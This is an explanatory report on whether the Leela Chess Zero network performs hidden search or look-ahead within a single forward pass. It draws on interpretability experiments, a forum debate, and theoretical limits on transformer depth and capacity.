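# Hidden search in neural networks: what behaviour can show, and which controls would settle the question

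## What would it mean for a network to search before it answers?

A neural network is a program whose behaviour depends on many numbers, called parameters, which training adjusts until the program's outputs fit a set of examples. Some networks play strong chess while computing each move in one forward pass, a single run from input to output with a fixed amount of computation and no written intermediate steps. Conventional chess programs play well because they search, trying out moves and replies on an internal board and comparing where they lead. Strong human players do something similar, less thoroughly. A network that finds a hard move in one pass may have learned to search internally in some way, or it may have learned so many patterns that it doesn't need to. The main test case is a network from the open-source chess program Leela Chess Zero (Leela).

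### One puzzle and three ways to solve it

*Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (Jenner, Kapur and colleagues, 2024) uses as its running example a puzzle in which White wins by giving up a knight. Black's king stands in the corner on h8 (column h, row 8), next to a pawn on h7. White's knight moves to g6 and gives check. The king cannot move to g8 because White's queen covers it, so Black has to take the knight with the pawn. The capture takes the pawn off the h-column, and White's rook moves from d4 to h4 and gives checkmate. No other first move wins. Leela's network solves the puzzle in a single pass, giving the knight move at least half of the probability.

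The crudest way for a network to arrive at that move is to recall a stored answer. Its training examples contained this position, or one with no important differences, and its parameters link the position directly to the move. This can work in the opening, where the same positions recur often. *Chessformer* (Monroe, Eilender and colleagues, 2026), a paper on the design behind Leela's newer networks, leaves out the first ten moves of each game when testing predictions of human moves, because a network can easily memorise them. A stored answer is a poor explanation for a move in a cluttered position from the middle of a game.

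A second way is to learn a pattern and its exceptions. p.b., a writer on the online forum LessWrong, describes how this might work for the knight sacrifice. During training, the network learns that a knight move to g6 is often good when the enemy king is on h8, a queen or bishop covers g8, and a rook or queen can move to the h-column. At first the network also proposes the sacrifice in positions where it fails. Further examples then teach it the exceptions, such as a black bishop on d2, which can retreat to h6 and block the rook's check, or a black knight on g2, which guards h4. After enough corrections the pattern is reliable, even though the network never plays through the moves.

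The third way is to work through the moves. The network would form some representation of the position after the knight check and the pawn capture, detect that the rook can then reach h4 with check and that Black has no escape, and therefore raise the probability of the knight move. With a bishop on d2, general knowledge of how bishops move would be enough for the network to find the block on h6, even if no training game had featured it.

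### Inside one forward pass

Leela's network is a transformer, like most language models. A language model treats text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Leela's network treats the board as 64 tokens, one for each square, and its internal state consists of a list of 768 numbers for each token. At the input, the list for a square encodes the piece on it and which other squares some piece could reach from it in one move on an empty board, so the network does not have to learn from scratch that d4 and h4 are one move apart.

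The state passes through 15 layers. In the first half of each layer, called attention, every square's list takes in information from the lists of other squares. Each layer has 24 attention heads, and each head computes its own 64-by-64 table of weights, which set how much information every square takes from every other. In the second half, a small sub-network updates each square's list separately. Jenner and colleagues report that the whole network has 109 million parameters, as does Cruz (2025) in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*. Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025) report about 95 million for the same network in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*.

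Two output stages, called heads, take the final state as input. The policy head gives a probability for each legal move. It scores a move using only the final lists for the square where the piece starts and the square where it lands. For the sacrifice, these are the knight's square and g6. Any information about h4 that affects the choice must therefore reach one of those two lists through attention at an earlier layer. The value head combines all 64 squares and gives the chances of a win, a draw and a loss.

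Sandmann and colleagues tracked the network's move preferences through the layers by applying the policy head to the unfinished state after each one. One of their puzzles uses the same kind of trick with the colours reversed. Black sacrifices a knight with check on g3, a pawn takes it, and a rook mates on h6. After the seventh layer, the knight move leads with 26.7% of the probability. After the tenth and eleventh, a queen check that merely loses the queen leads with almost half. After the thirteenth, an immediate rook move to h6 leads with 51.7%. The knight move leads again after the fourteenth layer and ends at 87.5%.

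These numbers are not enough to show that the network tries out candidate moves and rejects them, as a player might. The same sequence would appear if successive layers applied successive rules of thumb, with a crude one about queen checks giving way to finer ones, which is roughly how Sandmann and colleagues describe it.

### A network trained on the results of a search

Leela as a complete program does search. Around the network sits a separate piece of conventional code that runs a Monte Carlo tree search, a procedure that grows a tree of possible continuations from the current position. At each position in the tree the code follows the move with the highest value of

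Q + c · P · √(total visits) / (1 + N)

where Q is the average result of everything examined below that move so far, P is the probability that the policy head gives it, N is the number of times the search has already followed it, the total runs over all moves in the position, and c is a weight that grows slowly with the number of visits. A move thus attracts attention if it has turned out well, or if the policy head favours it and the search has hardly tried it. When the search arrives at a new position, the network evaluates that position once, and the code passes the result back up the tree. At the end the program plays the move with the most visits.

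The training data come from games that Leela plays against itself in this way. For each position, the policy head learns to match each move's share of the search's visits. If the search followed the knight move 800 times out of 1,000, the target for that move is 0.8. Training reduces −Σ π(a) log p(a), where π(a) is a move's share of the visits and p(a) is the policy head's probability for that move. The sum is smallest when the two distributions agree. The value head learns from the final result of the game. Jenner and colleagues note that the searches used to train this network came from an earlier model, so the network had no part in them. Monroe and colleagues report that a newer Leela network learned from games in which the search examined 600 positions for each move.

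Such training rewards a correct prediction however the network reaches it, so we have to examine the trained network to find out whether it searches. *Beyond Search-Imitation* (2026), which builds on another of the newer Leela networks, notes that the data come from games played with search but the network only imitates the recorded statistics. It could do this with a large enough stock of patterns. But a little internal search would also help it predict, in one pass, what a search of several hundred positions will conclude.

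For this reason, the main experiments on the network's internals use no external tree search. Jenner and colleagues give the network a position and take the policy head's output after one forward pass. They also retrained the network slightly so that it reads only the current position, rather than that position and the seven before it, and its playing strength stayed the same. The network still plays well without search. Jenner and colleagues point to a bot on the chess site Lichess that used only the policy head of a slightly smaller Leela network and reached a rating above 2600, well beyond most amateurs and below the best humans. Sandmann and colleagues ran the full network as a bot and got lower ratings, from about 2100 to 2300 depending on the time limit, though their bot played only other bots and sampled its first five moves from the policy.

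Researchers use "searchless" for two ways of playing. In the first, the network runs once on the current position and plays the policy head's top move. In the second, an outside program tries every legal move, runs the network on each resulting position, and picks the move with the best value. Monroe and colleagues rate their newer network at 2374 with the first method and 2466 with the second. Because the second method uses a hand-written loop to look one move ahead, the question about hidden search arises only for the first, where the network alone chooses the move.

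### Look-ahead, search and patterns

Chess programmers count half-moves, which are moves by one side. The knight sacrifice, the pawn capture and the rook's mate are three half-moves, so the rook's move is the "third move" in the studies of Leela. Players would call the same puzzle a mate in two because they count only the winner's moves. The principal variation is the best line of play for both sides from a given position. A motif is a recurring tactical pattern, such as a mate on the back row.

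Look-ahead means using a computed representation of a future move or state to choose the present move. If the network represents the rook's arrival on h4, and this representation raises the probability of the knight move, the network looks ahead, even if it considers no other line of play. In the podcast episode *38.3 - Erik Jenner on Learned Look-Ahead*, Jenner told Filan that his team would have liked to find a clear search tree but settled for this broader notion. He said it covers at least two different processes. The network might start from a checkmate and work back to the move that prepares it, or start from the moves now available and assess each by its best follow-up. The experiments do not distinguish between these processes.

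Search is look-ahead that compares several possible lines by their outcomes, so a network could look ahead without searching. It might examine one promising line and, if that line fails, fall back on a safe-looking move it has not examined. Jenner described to Filan a possible sign of real comparison. In a few hand-made positions where two different first moves both led to mate, disrupting one left the network's evaluation high, but disrupting both lowered it, as if either route sufficed. His team never tested this systematically, and it is not in the paper.

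Multi-move pattern recognition means choosing a move because the position matches a learned pattern, without working through the moves that follow. It is easy to mistake for look-ahead because the pattern's conditions include squares that later moves need. The pattern for the knight sacrifice, for example, must include the condition that h4 is safe for the rook, so a network that relies on the pattern also carries information about h4 and goes wrong if an experimenter erases it. This is p.b.'s objection to the evidence for look-ahead in Leela. Both explanations imply that the network has this information and that its output depends on it, but they differ on how the network produced the information.

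### A separate procedure or a matter of degree?

p.b. and Jenner argued this out on LessWrong after the paper appeared, and they turned out to disagree about what kind of difference it is.

For p.b., calculation is a distinct general procedure that repeatedly applies two fairly simple abilities, predicting plausible moves and judging positions, to the positions that arise along a line. Its generality lets it work on combinations nobody has seen before, and in a forced line it gives near certainty. Patterns, by contrast, improve by becoming more specialised, one exception at a time. p.b. would play the knight sacrifice instantly in a fast game, after a quick check that the conditions hold, but describes real calculation as an effortful, step-by-step process that turns up moves past experience would not have suggested. General, step-by-step computation that works on unfamiliar cases is often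 called "system two", after slow, deliberate human thought. The question matters to p.b. because it is about whether transformers develop this kind of computation.

Jenner sees a continuum from a lookup table to a brute-force tree search with no rules of thumb, and he thinks Leela is far from both ends. He illustrates it by gradually widening p.b.'s own example. A network could learn the knight pattern for exactly those squares. It could learn a version that also covers the mirror image, with the king on a8. It could learn the more abstract fact that the h7 pawn cannot really protect g6, because capturing there exposes the king, and then apply that fact to captures on g6 by other pieces. The network could widen the exceptions in the same way. Having learned that a bishop can block a rook's mate on h4, it might extend this to a rook on h3, to other columns, to mates by other pieces, or even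 to a rook that traps a queen.

p.b. accepted that there may be no sharp boundary and denied needing one. It is enough if some stretch of the scale is plainly pattern recognition and would still produce the experimental results. p.b. also expects a turning point. Pattern recognition improves by storing more, whereas a search procedure makes much of the stored knowledge superfluous, so a network that moved from one to the other should at some stage begin to shed what it had stored. On some toy tasks, networks do first memorise and later switch to a compact rule. p.b. doubts that this happened in Leela. Jenner answered that on his scale storage begins to shrink with the first step away from the lookup table, which leaves no special point in the middle. But he agreed on the substance: he expects most of Leela's parameters to hold knowledge and patterns.

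This exchange conflates how many kinds of position a mechanism covers (its breadth) with whether it represents a later move or state and uses it. Jenner's steps change the breadth but leave the second question open. A very broad rule about pawns that cannot recapture is still a rule about the present board, and a network could conceivably look two half-moves ahead only when there is a rook near the h-column. The definition of look-ahead given above does not require breadth, while p.b.'s "calculation" requires both properties, so some of the dispute is about terms. There is also a factual question, which is whether what Leela learned carries over to combinations that were missing from its training. p.b. proposed to test this by removing a motif from part of the training data. Jenner predicted that the network would cope if the missing motif were narrow, but was much less sure about a broad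 one such as all back-row mates.

### Three claims of different strength

Much of the remaining confusion comes from treating three claims as one. The weakest is that the network can search, meaning that its parameters contain machinery that compares lines in at least some positions. A stronger claim is that this machinery affects some of the network's outputs. The strongest is that it accounts for much of the network's performance. The first two could be true without the third if search decided the output in one position out of a thousand and patterns decided the rest.

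Even the second claim has a weak reading, that a process shifts a move's probability, and a strong one, that it changes which move ranks first. Sandmann and colleagues examined 8,648 puzzles in which an intermediate layer favoured the right move but the final output did not. They found that look-ahead raised the right move's probability in these puzzles, but not enough for it to rank first.

Jenner and colleagues make the first and second claims about look-ahead, not search, and only for selected positions. From 900,000 Lichess puzzles, they kept the 22,500 (2.5%) that a much smaller network failed and that Leela solved with a clear best line. They call look-ahead an important mechanism behind Leela's success on these puzzles, and they base this mainly on interventions in its internal state. Jenner has said that look-ahead may well account for only a small part of Leela's overall strength.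 In the interview with Filan, he guessed that it always runs to some extent but often matters little, because simpler rules have already determined the move. He also suspects that Leela sometimes compares several lines, but the paper does not claim this.

p.b. denies the third claim. After testing the network on composed chess problems, p.b. concluded that deliberate calculation cannot be a substantial part of how it solves puzzles or predicts results. About the first two claims p.b. is sceptical but more careful, and grants that the same results would fit a mixture in which patterns do most of the work and a general look-ahead occasionally helps.

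The two positions therefore conflict less than the argument suggests. p.b.'s main conclusion could still hold if look-ahead decides some hard puzzles, and so could the findings of Jenner and colleagues if patterns explain most of Leela's strength. They disagree directly about those 22,500 puzzles. Jenner and colleagues take the network's dependence on squares like h4 as a sign that it represents a future move, while p.b. takes it as one more condition in a well-learned pattern.

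## Why can different algorithms produce the same behaviour?

There are two obstacles to inferring a network's algorithm from its moves. A test covers only some positions, so it doesn't show what the network would do in the rest. And even a complete list of its moves, one for every legal position, wouldn't show how the network computes them, because different algorithms can compute the same function. For example, one program sorts a list by swapping neighbouring items until nothing is out of order, and another splits the list, sorts the halves and merges them. Both return the same result for every list, so nobody could tell them apart from the results alone.

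### What a finite experiment leaves open

The mathematician Edward Moore made the problem of limited tests precise in 1956, in *Gedanken-experiments on Sequential Machines*. A sequential machine has a finite number of internal states. At each step it receives an input, moves to a state that depends on the input and its previous state, and gives an output. The experimenter chooses the inputs and records the outputs but cannot see the internal states. Moore proved that for any machine and any finite experiment on it, some other machine would have produced the same record but would behave differently in a further experiment.

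Suppose a box has output 0 for a thousand inputs in a row. It may have a single state and always output 0, or it may contain a counter that makes it output 1 after the first thousand inputs. Testing another thousand inputs would reveal that counter, but would miss one that makes the switch after three thousand.

Moore also showed that it helps to know a limit on the number of states in the box. A machine that counts to a thousand needs about a thousand states, so an experimenter who knows that the box has only ten can rule it out. If two states of an n-state machine differ in behaviour at all, some sequence of at most n − 1 inputs reveals the difference. Such a limit therefore lets a finite experiment determine how the box would respond to untried inputs. The experiment still doesn't determine the internal design, since a machine with redundant states can behave exactly like a smaller one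 for ever.

### A machine that stores every conversation

In *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), Block argued against the view that intelligence is simply the capacity to give sensible replies in conversation, whatever the other party says. He imagined a team of programmers who list every conversation that can be typed in an hour and in which one party's lines make sense. A machine stores the list. When someone types a sentence, the machine finds the stored conversations that begin with it, picks one at random and types the second line. After the person's next sentence, it keeps only the conversations that begin with those three lines, and so on. The machine would pass any one-hour test, but Block says it has "the intelligence of a toaster".

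In a variant, the programmers store the conversations as a tree, with one prepared reply to each possible remark. Block calls this machine a "tree-searcher", but it only follows the branch that matches the conversation. It does not search in the sense that matters for Leela, because it never compares where different branches lead. If anyone compared replies by their consequences, the programmers did so before the conversation began.

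Block argues that such a machine only has to be logically possible, even if nobody could build it, because he is refuting a claim about what intelligence is. He also calculates how long its list would have to be. George Miller had estimated that there are about 10³⁰ grammatical English sentences of twenty words. If 10¹⁵ of them make sense (a number Block admits is arbitrary) and an hour of conversation has room for a hundred, the list needs 10¹⁵⁰⁰ entries, more than there are particles in the universe. Block adds that clever storage could shrink the list, but it would still become unmanageable as conversations got longer.

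Following a suggestion by Daniel Dennett, Block then considers a revised definition, on which a system is intelligent if it replies sensibly without needing such explosively growing resources. He points out that this concedes his case, because the new condition concerns what happens inside the system. A later reply to him, *Behaviorism and psychologism*, argues that the machine lacks intelligence because of its linguistic behaviour, not its internal processing. This report doesn't need to settle that dispute about intelligence, because search is by definition a kind of process. But anyone who explains a real network's chess by a stored table needs a table that would fit in the network, not just one that is logically possible.

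### What counting rules out

Leela's network is too small to store a move for every legal chess position. John Tromp, a computer scientist, estimated by random sampling that there are about 4.8 × 10⁴⁴ such positions. A typical position has some 30 legal moves, so recording one of them takes about 5 bits. The network has 109 million parameters. If each holds 32 bits and all of them are used for storage, the network has room for roughly 700 million moves. Its real capacity is surely lower, but even with that much room, a full table would be too large by a factor of nearly 10³⁶.

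A network might have room for a table of moves that covers only its training positions. In *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024) trained networks on about 530 million positions from 10 million human games. Their largest network, with 270 million parameters, has more than enough bits in principle to store a best move for each position, so counting bits cannot rule out that it memorised its training set.

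Memory of this kind isn't enough to explain the network's success on new positions. The network solved 95.4% of 10,000 puzzles, where a solution counted only if every move was right. Only 1.33% of the starting positions, or about 133, also occurred in the training data, so the network solved more than 9,400 puzzles whose starting positions were not in that data. The overlap was larger for positions from ordinary games (14.7%), mostly because of the openings.

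Memorising exact positions cannot explain the results. Ruoss and colleagues conclude this of memorisation in general, but their overlap figure counts only identical boards, so a position that differs from a training example by one irrelevant pawn counts as new. A pattern such as the knight sacrifice on g6 depends on perhaps a dozen squares. If twenty of the other squares could each be either empty or occupied without affecting the sacrifice, this one pattern would cover 2²⁰ boards, over a million. A network with a large stock of patterns and exceptions could therefore handle an enormous number of unfamiliar positions. Nobody knows how many patterns strong play requires, so counting cannot currently rule this out.

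### Learning the results of a search

The labels in this data set came from Stockfish, a leading chess program that searches through possible future moves. Stockfish spent 50 milliseconds on each legal move in every position and estimated the percentage chance of winning after it, producing 15.3 billion estimates. In the main experiments, the network receives a position and one legal move, and predicts which of 128 equal ranges contains Stockfish's estimate. To choose a move, a program runs the network once for each legal move and plays the one with the highest expected chance of winning. The program doesn't show the network the resulting position or explore any later moves.

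Suppose that giving up the queen forces mate four moves later. Stockfish finds the mate and gives the queen move a value near 100%. The training example then consists of the present position, the queen move and that number. Because the number already reflects what happens four moves later, the network can learn to link features of the present board directly to it. Afterwards the network will recommend similar sacrifices in new positions. The foresight may have come entirely from Stockfish, although an observer who sees only the moves will think that the network foresaw the mate. The paper's title uses the word "amortized" because the heavy computation takes place once, when the researchers prepare the data, and the network then gives approximate answers with little computation. The same reasoning applies to Leela, whose network learned to predict how a tree search distributed its visits.

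Training rewards only the outputs, so other factors determine whether a network learns to search or to rely on patterns. These include which solution is easier to reach from the starting parameters and which fits into the available layers.

Ruoss and colleagues suggest that the network has absorbed an approximate version of Stockfish's search-based method for estimating values. Their experiments support the claim that the network approximates the values, but they did not test whether it follows anything like Stockfish's steps. On the chess site Lichess, the largest network reached a rating of 2895 against humans, which is grandmaster level, and 2299 against other programs. Stockfish, with the time limit used for the labels, scored 2713 against programs and solved 99.8% of the puzzles. This gap doesn't show which method the network uses, because a network with an incomplete stock of patterns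 and one that searched less deeply would both fall short of Stockfish.

In a story by Block, Jones plays chess against two grandmasters at once, with Black against one and White against the other. He copies each grandmaster's moves onto the other board, so the two are really playing each other, and Jones looks like a genius. Unlike Jones, the network that imitates Stockfish doesn't receive moves from Stockfish during the game. It is closer to the conversation machine, whose programmers had finished their work before anyone asked a question.

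Block argues, however, that the conversation machine is unintelligent because its processing is elementary, not because its answers are borrowed. A machine with the same contents that came about by cosmic accident would be no more intelligent. The same distinction applies to chess. A student who learns by guessing a grandmaster's moves may end up calculating, and a network trained on Stockfish's evaluations may end up searching. The network's training explains how it could make far-sighted moves without search. That is a reason not to infer search from the moves, but not a reason to infer that search is absent.

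### The same steps in a different form

In the 1970s, psychologists debated whether people store mental images as something like pictures or as abstract statements. Anderson (1978), in *The Status of Arguments Concerning Representations for Mental Imagery*, argued that behaviour alone could not settle the matter, because an experiment tests a representation together with the process that uses it, and a change in one can make up for a change in the other.

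One example is an experiment in which people see a tilted letter and decide whether it is normal or mirror-reversed. They take longer when the letter is tilted further. On the picture account, the mind holds a grid of filled and empty cells, rotates it in small steps until the letter is upright, and compares it with a stored grid. On the statement account, the mind holds a list of facts about the letter's lines, including their lengths and angles. It changes the number for the letter's orientation in small steps, then compares the list with a stored list. The two accounts predict the same answers and delays.

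The general proof is short. Let T be the step that turns one picture x into the next picture y, and let f translate pictures into statements without losing any distinction that the picture account needs, so that an inverse f⁻¹ translates them back. The statement account can then use the step

T* = f ∘ T ∘ f⁻¹

which, read from right to left, means translating back into a picture, applying T, and translating the result into statements. Since T takes x to y, T* takes f(x) to f(y). The two accounts stay matched at every stage and end in the same response. For the timing to match as well, the translations must be fast enough, which Anderson assumes. He notes that a simpler direct step often exists anyway, as with the number for the letter's orientation.

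Hayes-Roth (1978), in *Distinguishing theories of representation*, replied that the theorem does not support these conclusions. He disputed that an invertible function connects the states of the rival theories, and held that different representations can lead to qualitatively different performance. His objection is strongest when memory and time are short, because a translation that is possible in principle may then need too much of either. Anderson allowed for other evidence, including physiological data, and pointed out that experiments can still refute a model along with all its equivalents.

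The proof has limited bearing on the dispute about Leela because Anderson's substitute copies the original step by step. If the original works out the position after the knight check and uses it to choose a move, the substitute contains a translation of that position and uses it in the same way, so it looks ahead too. Behaviour can't show whether a network represents the future position as a whole board or as a list of changed squares, but the network looks ahead in either case. A network that relies on patterns leaves out these steps, and Anderson's construction does not produce such a network.

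His demand that a claim about representation also include the process is more useful here, because both explanations of Leela's play imply that the network has information about h4. Psychologists could get hints about the process from reaction times, but a forward pass uses the same amount of computation for every position, so timing cannot show whether one puzzle took more steps than another.

### A task meant to separate planning from habit

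Psychologists and neuroscientists have built experiments to distinguish people who plan from people who act out of habit. The best known is the two-step task, which Nathaniel Daw and colleagues introduced in 2011. *When Does Model-Based Control Pay Off?* (2016) describes the design. A participant first chooses between options A and B. Option A leads to a green screen 70% of the time and a yellow screen 30% of the time. Option B does the reverse. On either screen, the participant makes a second choice and may win money. The chances of a reward drift slowly between 25% and 75%, so participants have to keep learning.

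The informative cases are those in which a choice has its less likely result. Suppose a participant chooses A, lands on yellow against the odds, and wins. A habit learner strengthens whatever came before the reward and becomes more likely to choose A again. A planner concludes that yellow is now worth more, and B is the better way to get there. If both screens had a value of 0.5 and the win raises yellow to 0.6, then

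value of A = 0.7 × 0.5 + 0.3 × 0.6 = 0.53

value of B = 0.3 × 0.5 + 0.7 × 0.6 = 0.57

and the planner switches to B. After a loss on yellow, the planner has reason to stay with A, which usually avoids yellow, while the habit learner moves away from A.

| What happened after choosing A | Habit learner's next choice | Planner's next choice |
|---|---|---|
| Green (common), reward | A | A |
| Green (common), no reward | B | B |
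| Yellow (rare), reward | A | B |
| Yellow (rare), no reward | B | A |

The table shows tendencies, since real participants also act on earlier trials and sometimes choose at random. Over many trials, a habit learner's choices depend on whether the last trial was rewarded, and a planner's depend on the combination of reward and transition. *When Does Model-Based Control Pay Off?* reports simulations in which planning did not improve performance on this task, so a researcher has to look at the pattern of choices rather than the total winnings.

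Akam, Costa and Dayan (2015), in *Simple Plans or Sophisticated Habits?*, showed by simulation that even this pattern can mislead, because under some conditions strategies that do no planning can produce the planner's choices. *The Anterior Cingulate Cortex Predicts Future States to Mediate Model-Based Action Selection* (2021) describes how a habit can do this. The learner chooses B if rewards have recently appeared at yellow, and A if they have recently appeared at green. It can learn both rules by trial and error, without representing that B leads to yellow. This is possible because the reward chances drift slowly, so each rule keeps working for many trials.

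This learner matches the planner in all four rows of the table. It chooses B after a win on yellow or a loss on green, and A after a loss on yellow or a win on green. The rare transitions distinguish planning from a simple habit, but not from a habit that takes account of where the reward appeared. Multi-move pattern recognition is the chess equivalent of this second kind of habit.

To deal with this, the 2021 study occasionally reversed the transitions, so that A now usually led to yellow and B to green. A planner who notices the reversal uses the new route at once. A learner with the habit of choosing B when yellow is rewarded now goes to the wrong screen, and needs new wins and losses to correct the habit. The reversals help because they break a connection the habit relied on, whereas more trials of the original task would have given the learner more practice at the habit. *Understanding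 dual process cognition via the minimum description length principle* (2024) used a version in which a signal tells participants about each reversal.

### How much does a solved puzzle count?

The likelihood ratio measures how strongly an observation favours one explanation over another. It is the probability of the observation under the first explanation divided by its probability under the second. Multiplying the odds before the observation by this ratio gives the odds after it.

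Suppose, hypothetically, that a network has a 90% chance of solving a certain puzzle if it searches and an 80% chance if it relies on patterns. Solving the puzzle would favour search by 0.9 / 0.8, or 1.125 to 1. Someone who thought there was a 20% chance that the network searches should then raise that to about 22%. Failure would be stronger evidence, favouring patterns by 0.2 / 0.1, or 2 to 1.

Small ratios multiply across puzzles, so twenty successes in a row would favour search by about 10.5 to 1 if the puzzles are independent. They are not independent if they all use the same motif, because a network that has learned the pattern will solve them all. Even a high score can slightly favour patterns, as with seventeen successes and three failures (85%), where the ratio is about 0.93.

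This reasoning assumes that the pattern account's probability of success is fixed at 80%. But after a success, a defender of that account can suppose that the training data contained enough similar examples to teach the pattern. This raises the probability to 90%, the same as under the search account, and the ratio falls to 1. After a failure, the defender can suppose that the examples were missing. A defender of the search account can likewise say that the line may have been too long for the network to follow. If defenders can adjust an account afterwards to fit either result, its fit with the actual result doesn't support it.

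When the training data is unknown, it is fairer to average over the possibilities. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a network that searches solves the puzzle 90% of the time, while one that relies on patterns solves it 90% of the time if the motif was common in training and 30% of the time if it was absent. Someone who is 90% sure that the motif was common should expect the pattern-based network to succeed with probability 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.3 = 0.84, so a solved puzzle favours search by only 1.07 to 1. Someone who gives the motif only a 10% chance of having been common should expect success with probability 0.36, so the same result favours search by 2.5 to 1. The two can agree about everything the network did and still disagree about how strongly it supports search, because they made different guesses about the training data.

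The pattern account therefore predicts little until the training data are known. If an experimenter had removed the motif from the data, the account would have to predict a 30% chance of success. A success would then favour search by 3 to 1, and a failure would favour patterns by 7 to 1.

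## How much search could fit into one forward pass?

Counting parameters showed that Leela's network cannot store a move for every chess position. Counting layers gives a similar argument against some kinds of search, also without inspecting the network's internals. Each layer works on the output of the layer before it, so a 15-layer network can perform only a limited number of sequential steps. It cannot be using a procedure that needs more sequential steps than its layers allow.

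A conventional chess program has no such limit, since it can go on trying moves for as long as the clock allows.

### Steps in sequence and steps in parallel

A network does a huge amount of arithmetic in each layer, but most of it happens in parallel. Adding eight numbers one after another takes seven steps. Adding them in pairs takes three steps, with four additions in the first, two in the second and one in the third. Both methods use seven additions, but adding in pairs shortens the longest chain of operations that depend on one another.

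Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah (2026), in *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth*, use the length of this chain to measure how much reasoning a language model could do without writing any of it down. They break the network into simple operations, such as adding or multiplying two numbers, and count the longest chain between one readable token and the next. They calculate that this chain has at most 4,490 operations in Google's Gemma 3 model with 1 billion parameters, and at most 11,662 in the one with 27 billion. Doubling the length of the text adds only 8 operations in the smaller model and 20 in the larger, because summing twice as many numbers takes just one more round of adding pairs.

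These operations are much smaller than steps of reasoning. In Leela's network, multiplying the 768 numbers for one square by a set of weights and adding up the products takes a chain of 11 operations. Nobody knows how many operations a network needs to work out the position after a chess move, so a chain of several thousand might cover only a few moves. Layers are a more useful unit for chess, because squares exchange information only through attention, which happens once per layer. Leela's network has 15 layers, so a computation can pass results between squares at most 15 times.

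### What a fixed number of layers cannot compute

Merrill and Sabharwal (2022), in *The Parallelism Tradeoff*, proved that a transformer can compute only what a class of circuits called TC⁰ can compute, if its number of layers doesn't grow with the input and every number inside it has at most O(log n) bits of precision, where n is the number of input tokens. That precision is enough to point to any token, but too little to pack a long input into a single number. TC⁰ circuits have a fixed depth, and their size grows no faster than some power of n. Each of their gates checks whether at least, or at most, k of its inputs are 1.

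Most theorists believe TC⁰ leaves out many problems that seem to need long chains of dependent steps. If they are right, no transformer of this kind can solve those problems exactly at every size. Merrill and Sabharwal's examples include AI planning (the general problem of finding a sequence of actions that reaches a goal) and solving systems of linear equations.

The theorem leaves open whether a transformer can plan in one pass when playing chess, because it describes what happens as n grows without limit, and a chessboard always has 64 squares. Merrill and Sabharwal point out that transformers may easily solve the same problems when the input is small. The theorem also concerns exact solutions, whereas a chess network can play very well and still get some positions wrong.

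The limit on size matters as much as the limit on depth. A lookup table needs very little depth, so without a size limit a shallow circuit could compute any function of a fixed-size input. Brown-Cohen and colleagues restrict the size of their circuits for this reason. A depth argument about chess therefore has to account for how much the network can compute in parallel as well as how many steps it can take in sequence.

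### How a few layers can cover many steps

A network can sometimes cover more than one step per layer. Sanford, Hsu and Telgarsky (2024), in *Transformers, parallel computation, and logarithmic depth*, studied a task that involves following pointers through a string such as

b a e b c a b e b d e a

The last letter is an a. The first hop goes back to the previous a and takes the letter after it, which is b. The second hop goes back from that b to the previous b and takes the letter after it, which is c. Sanford and colleagues proved that a transformer can follow k hops with ⌊log₂ k⌋ + 2 layers, where the brackets mean rounding down, even though k hops seem to require k steps in a row.

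This works because each layer updates all positions in the string at the same time. Once every position has a record of where one hop from it leads, the next layer can copy to each position the record stored at its destination, which shows where two hops lead. Another layer extends this to four hops and another to eight, and sixteen hops take six layers in total.

Small transformers learned to do this from examples. On strings of 100 letters, networks with four layers handled up to 4 hops, those with five up to 8, and those with six up to 16. Their attention patterns closely matched the intermediate results used in the proof. Sanford and colleagues also showed that the depth of relatively narrow networks must grow at least in proportion to log k, but this result depends on an unproved conjecture about parallel computers. Their model sets no limit on computation within a single token, so it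 counts only the exchanges between tokens.

Merrill and Sabharwal (2025), in *A Little Depth Goes a Long Way*, construct a transformer that decides whether a path connects two points in a network of n points. If standard conjectures hold, no fixed number of layers is enough to do this for every n. The transformer first records which pairs of points are directly linked. It then repeatedly checks, for every pair, whether two known paths connect them through a third point. Each round of checks takes two layers and doubles the length of path the transformer can detect. The whole construction takes 18 + 2⌈log₂ n⌉ layers, where the brackets mean rounding up, so 32 layers are enough for 128 points.

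However, the construction uses n³ blank tokens as working space, which is more than two million for 128 points. It also wouldn't fit into Leela's 15 layers, but this proves little because the construction's first 17 layers mostly work out which token stands for which pair or triple of points. A network with a more convenient input might need far fewer layers.

Doubling probably helps less with a line of chess moves. In both of these tasks, each place on a possible path has its own tokens, so the network can work on later parts of the path before it has followed the earlier ones. In chess, each place is a whole position, and Leela's network has 64 tokens for the current position. It can't work out the continuation from a position four half-moves ahead unless it represents that position in some way.

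Another experiment in the 2025 paper helps to show which part of a search a network could shorten. Its task resembles watching someone shuffle five cups many times and saying where each cup ended up. A network can combine the first shuffle with the second and the third with the fourth without using the cups' starting positions, then combine those results, doubling the number of shuffles covered at each step. A fixed line of chess moves can be combined in much the same way, because grouping the moves differently doesn't change their overall effect on the board. Choosing the moves is different because a good reply depends on the position it answers.

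Merrill and Sabharwal trained transformers of different sizes on this task and measured how many shuffles each could follow with at least 95% accuracy. According to the curves they fitted to their best runs, a six-layer network could follow about 23 shuffles and a 24-layer network about 310. Adding width helped much less. Doubling the width of a six-layer network added about seven shuffles.

### Counting the lines in chess

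If a search tries all of the roughly 30 legal moves at every turn, the number of lines after h half-moves is about 30ʰ. The number is much smaller if the search already has the right moves for the winning side and only needs to check the replies.

| Half-moves | All moves for both sides | One move for the winner, 30 replies | One move for the winner, 2 replies |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 27,000 | 30 | 2 |
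| 5 | 24.3 million | 900 | 4 |
| 7 | about 22 billion | 27,000 | 8 |

After the knight sacrifice on g6, Black has only one legal reply, so the winning line does not branch. Checks and captures often limit the opponent's replies in this way, so long combinations can be easier to calculate than quiet positions.

An ordinary program can search a large tree with little memory because it examines one line at a time and reuses the same memory for each. A forward pass has only 15 layers, so it cannot work through thousands of lines one after another. It would have to examine most of them in parallel and keep their results separate.

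Leela's network has too little room for a deep search of the full tree. Its internal state holds only 64 × 768 = 49,152 numbers. For a full tree of three half-moves, that leaves fewer than two numbers per line. For five half-moves, almost 500 lines would have to share each number. Arithmetic also limits the search. If the network uses each of its 109 million parameters once for every square, it performs roughly 7 billion multiplications in a pass. A full tree of seven half-moves has three times as many lines.

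These figures rule out a search that tries every move to a depth of five or seven half-moves and treats each line separately. The case against such a search is weaker at three half-moves, but it would still use nearly all the space the network needs for everything else.

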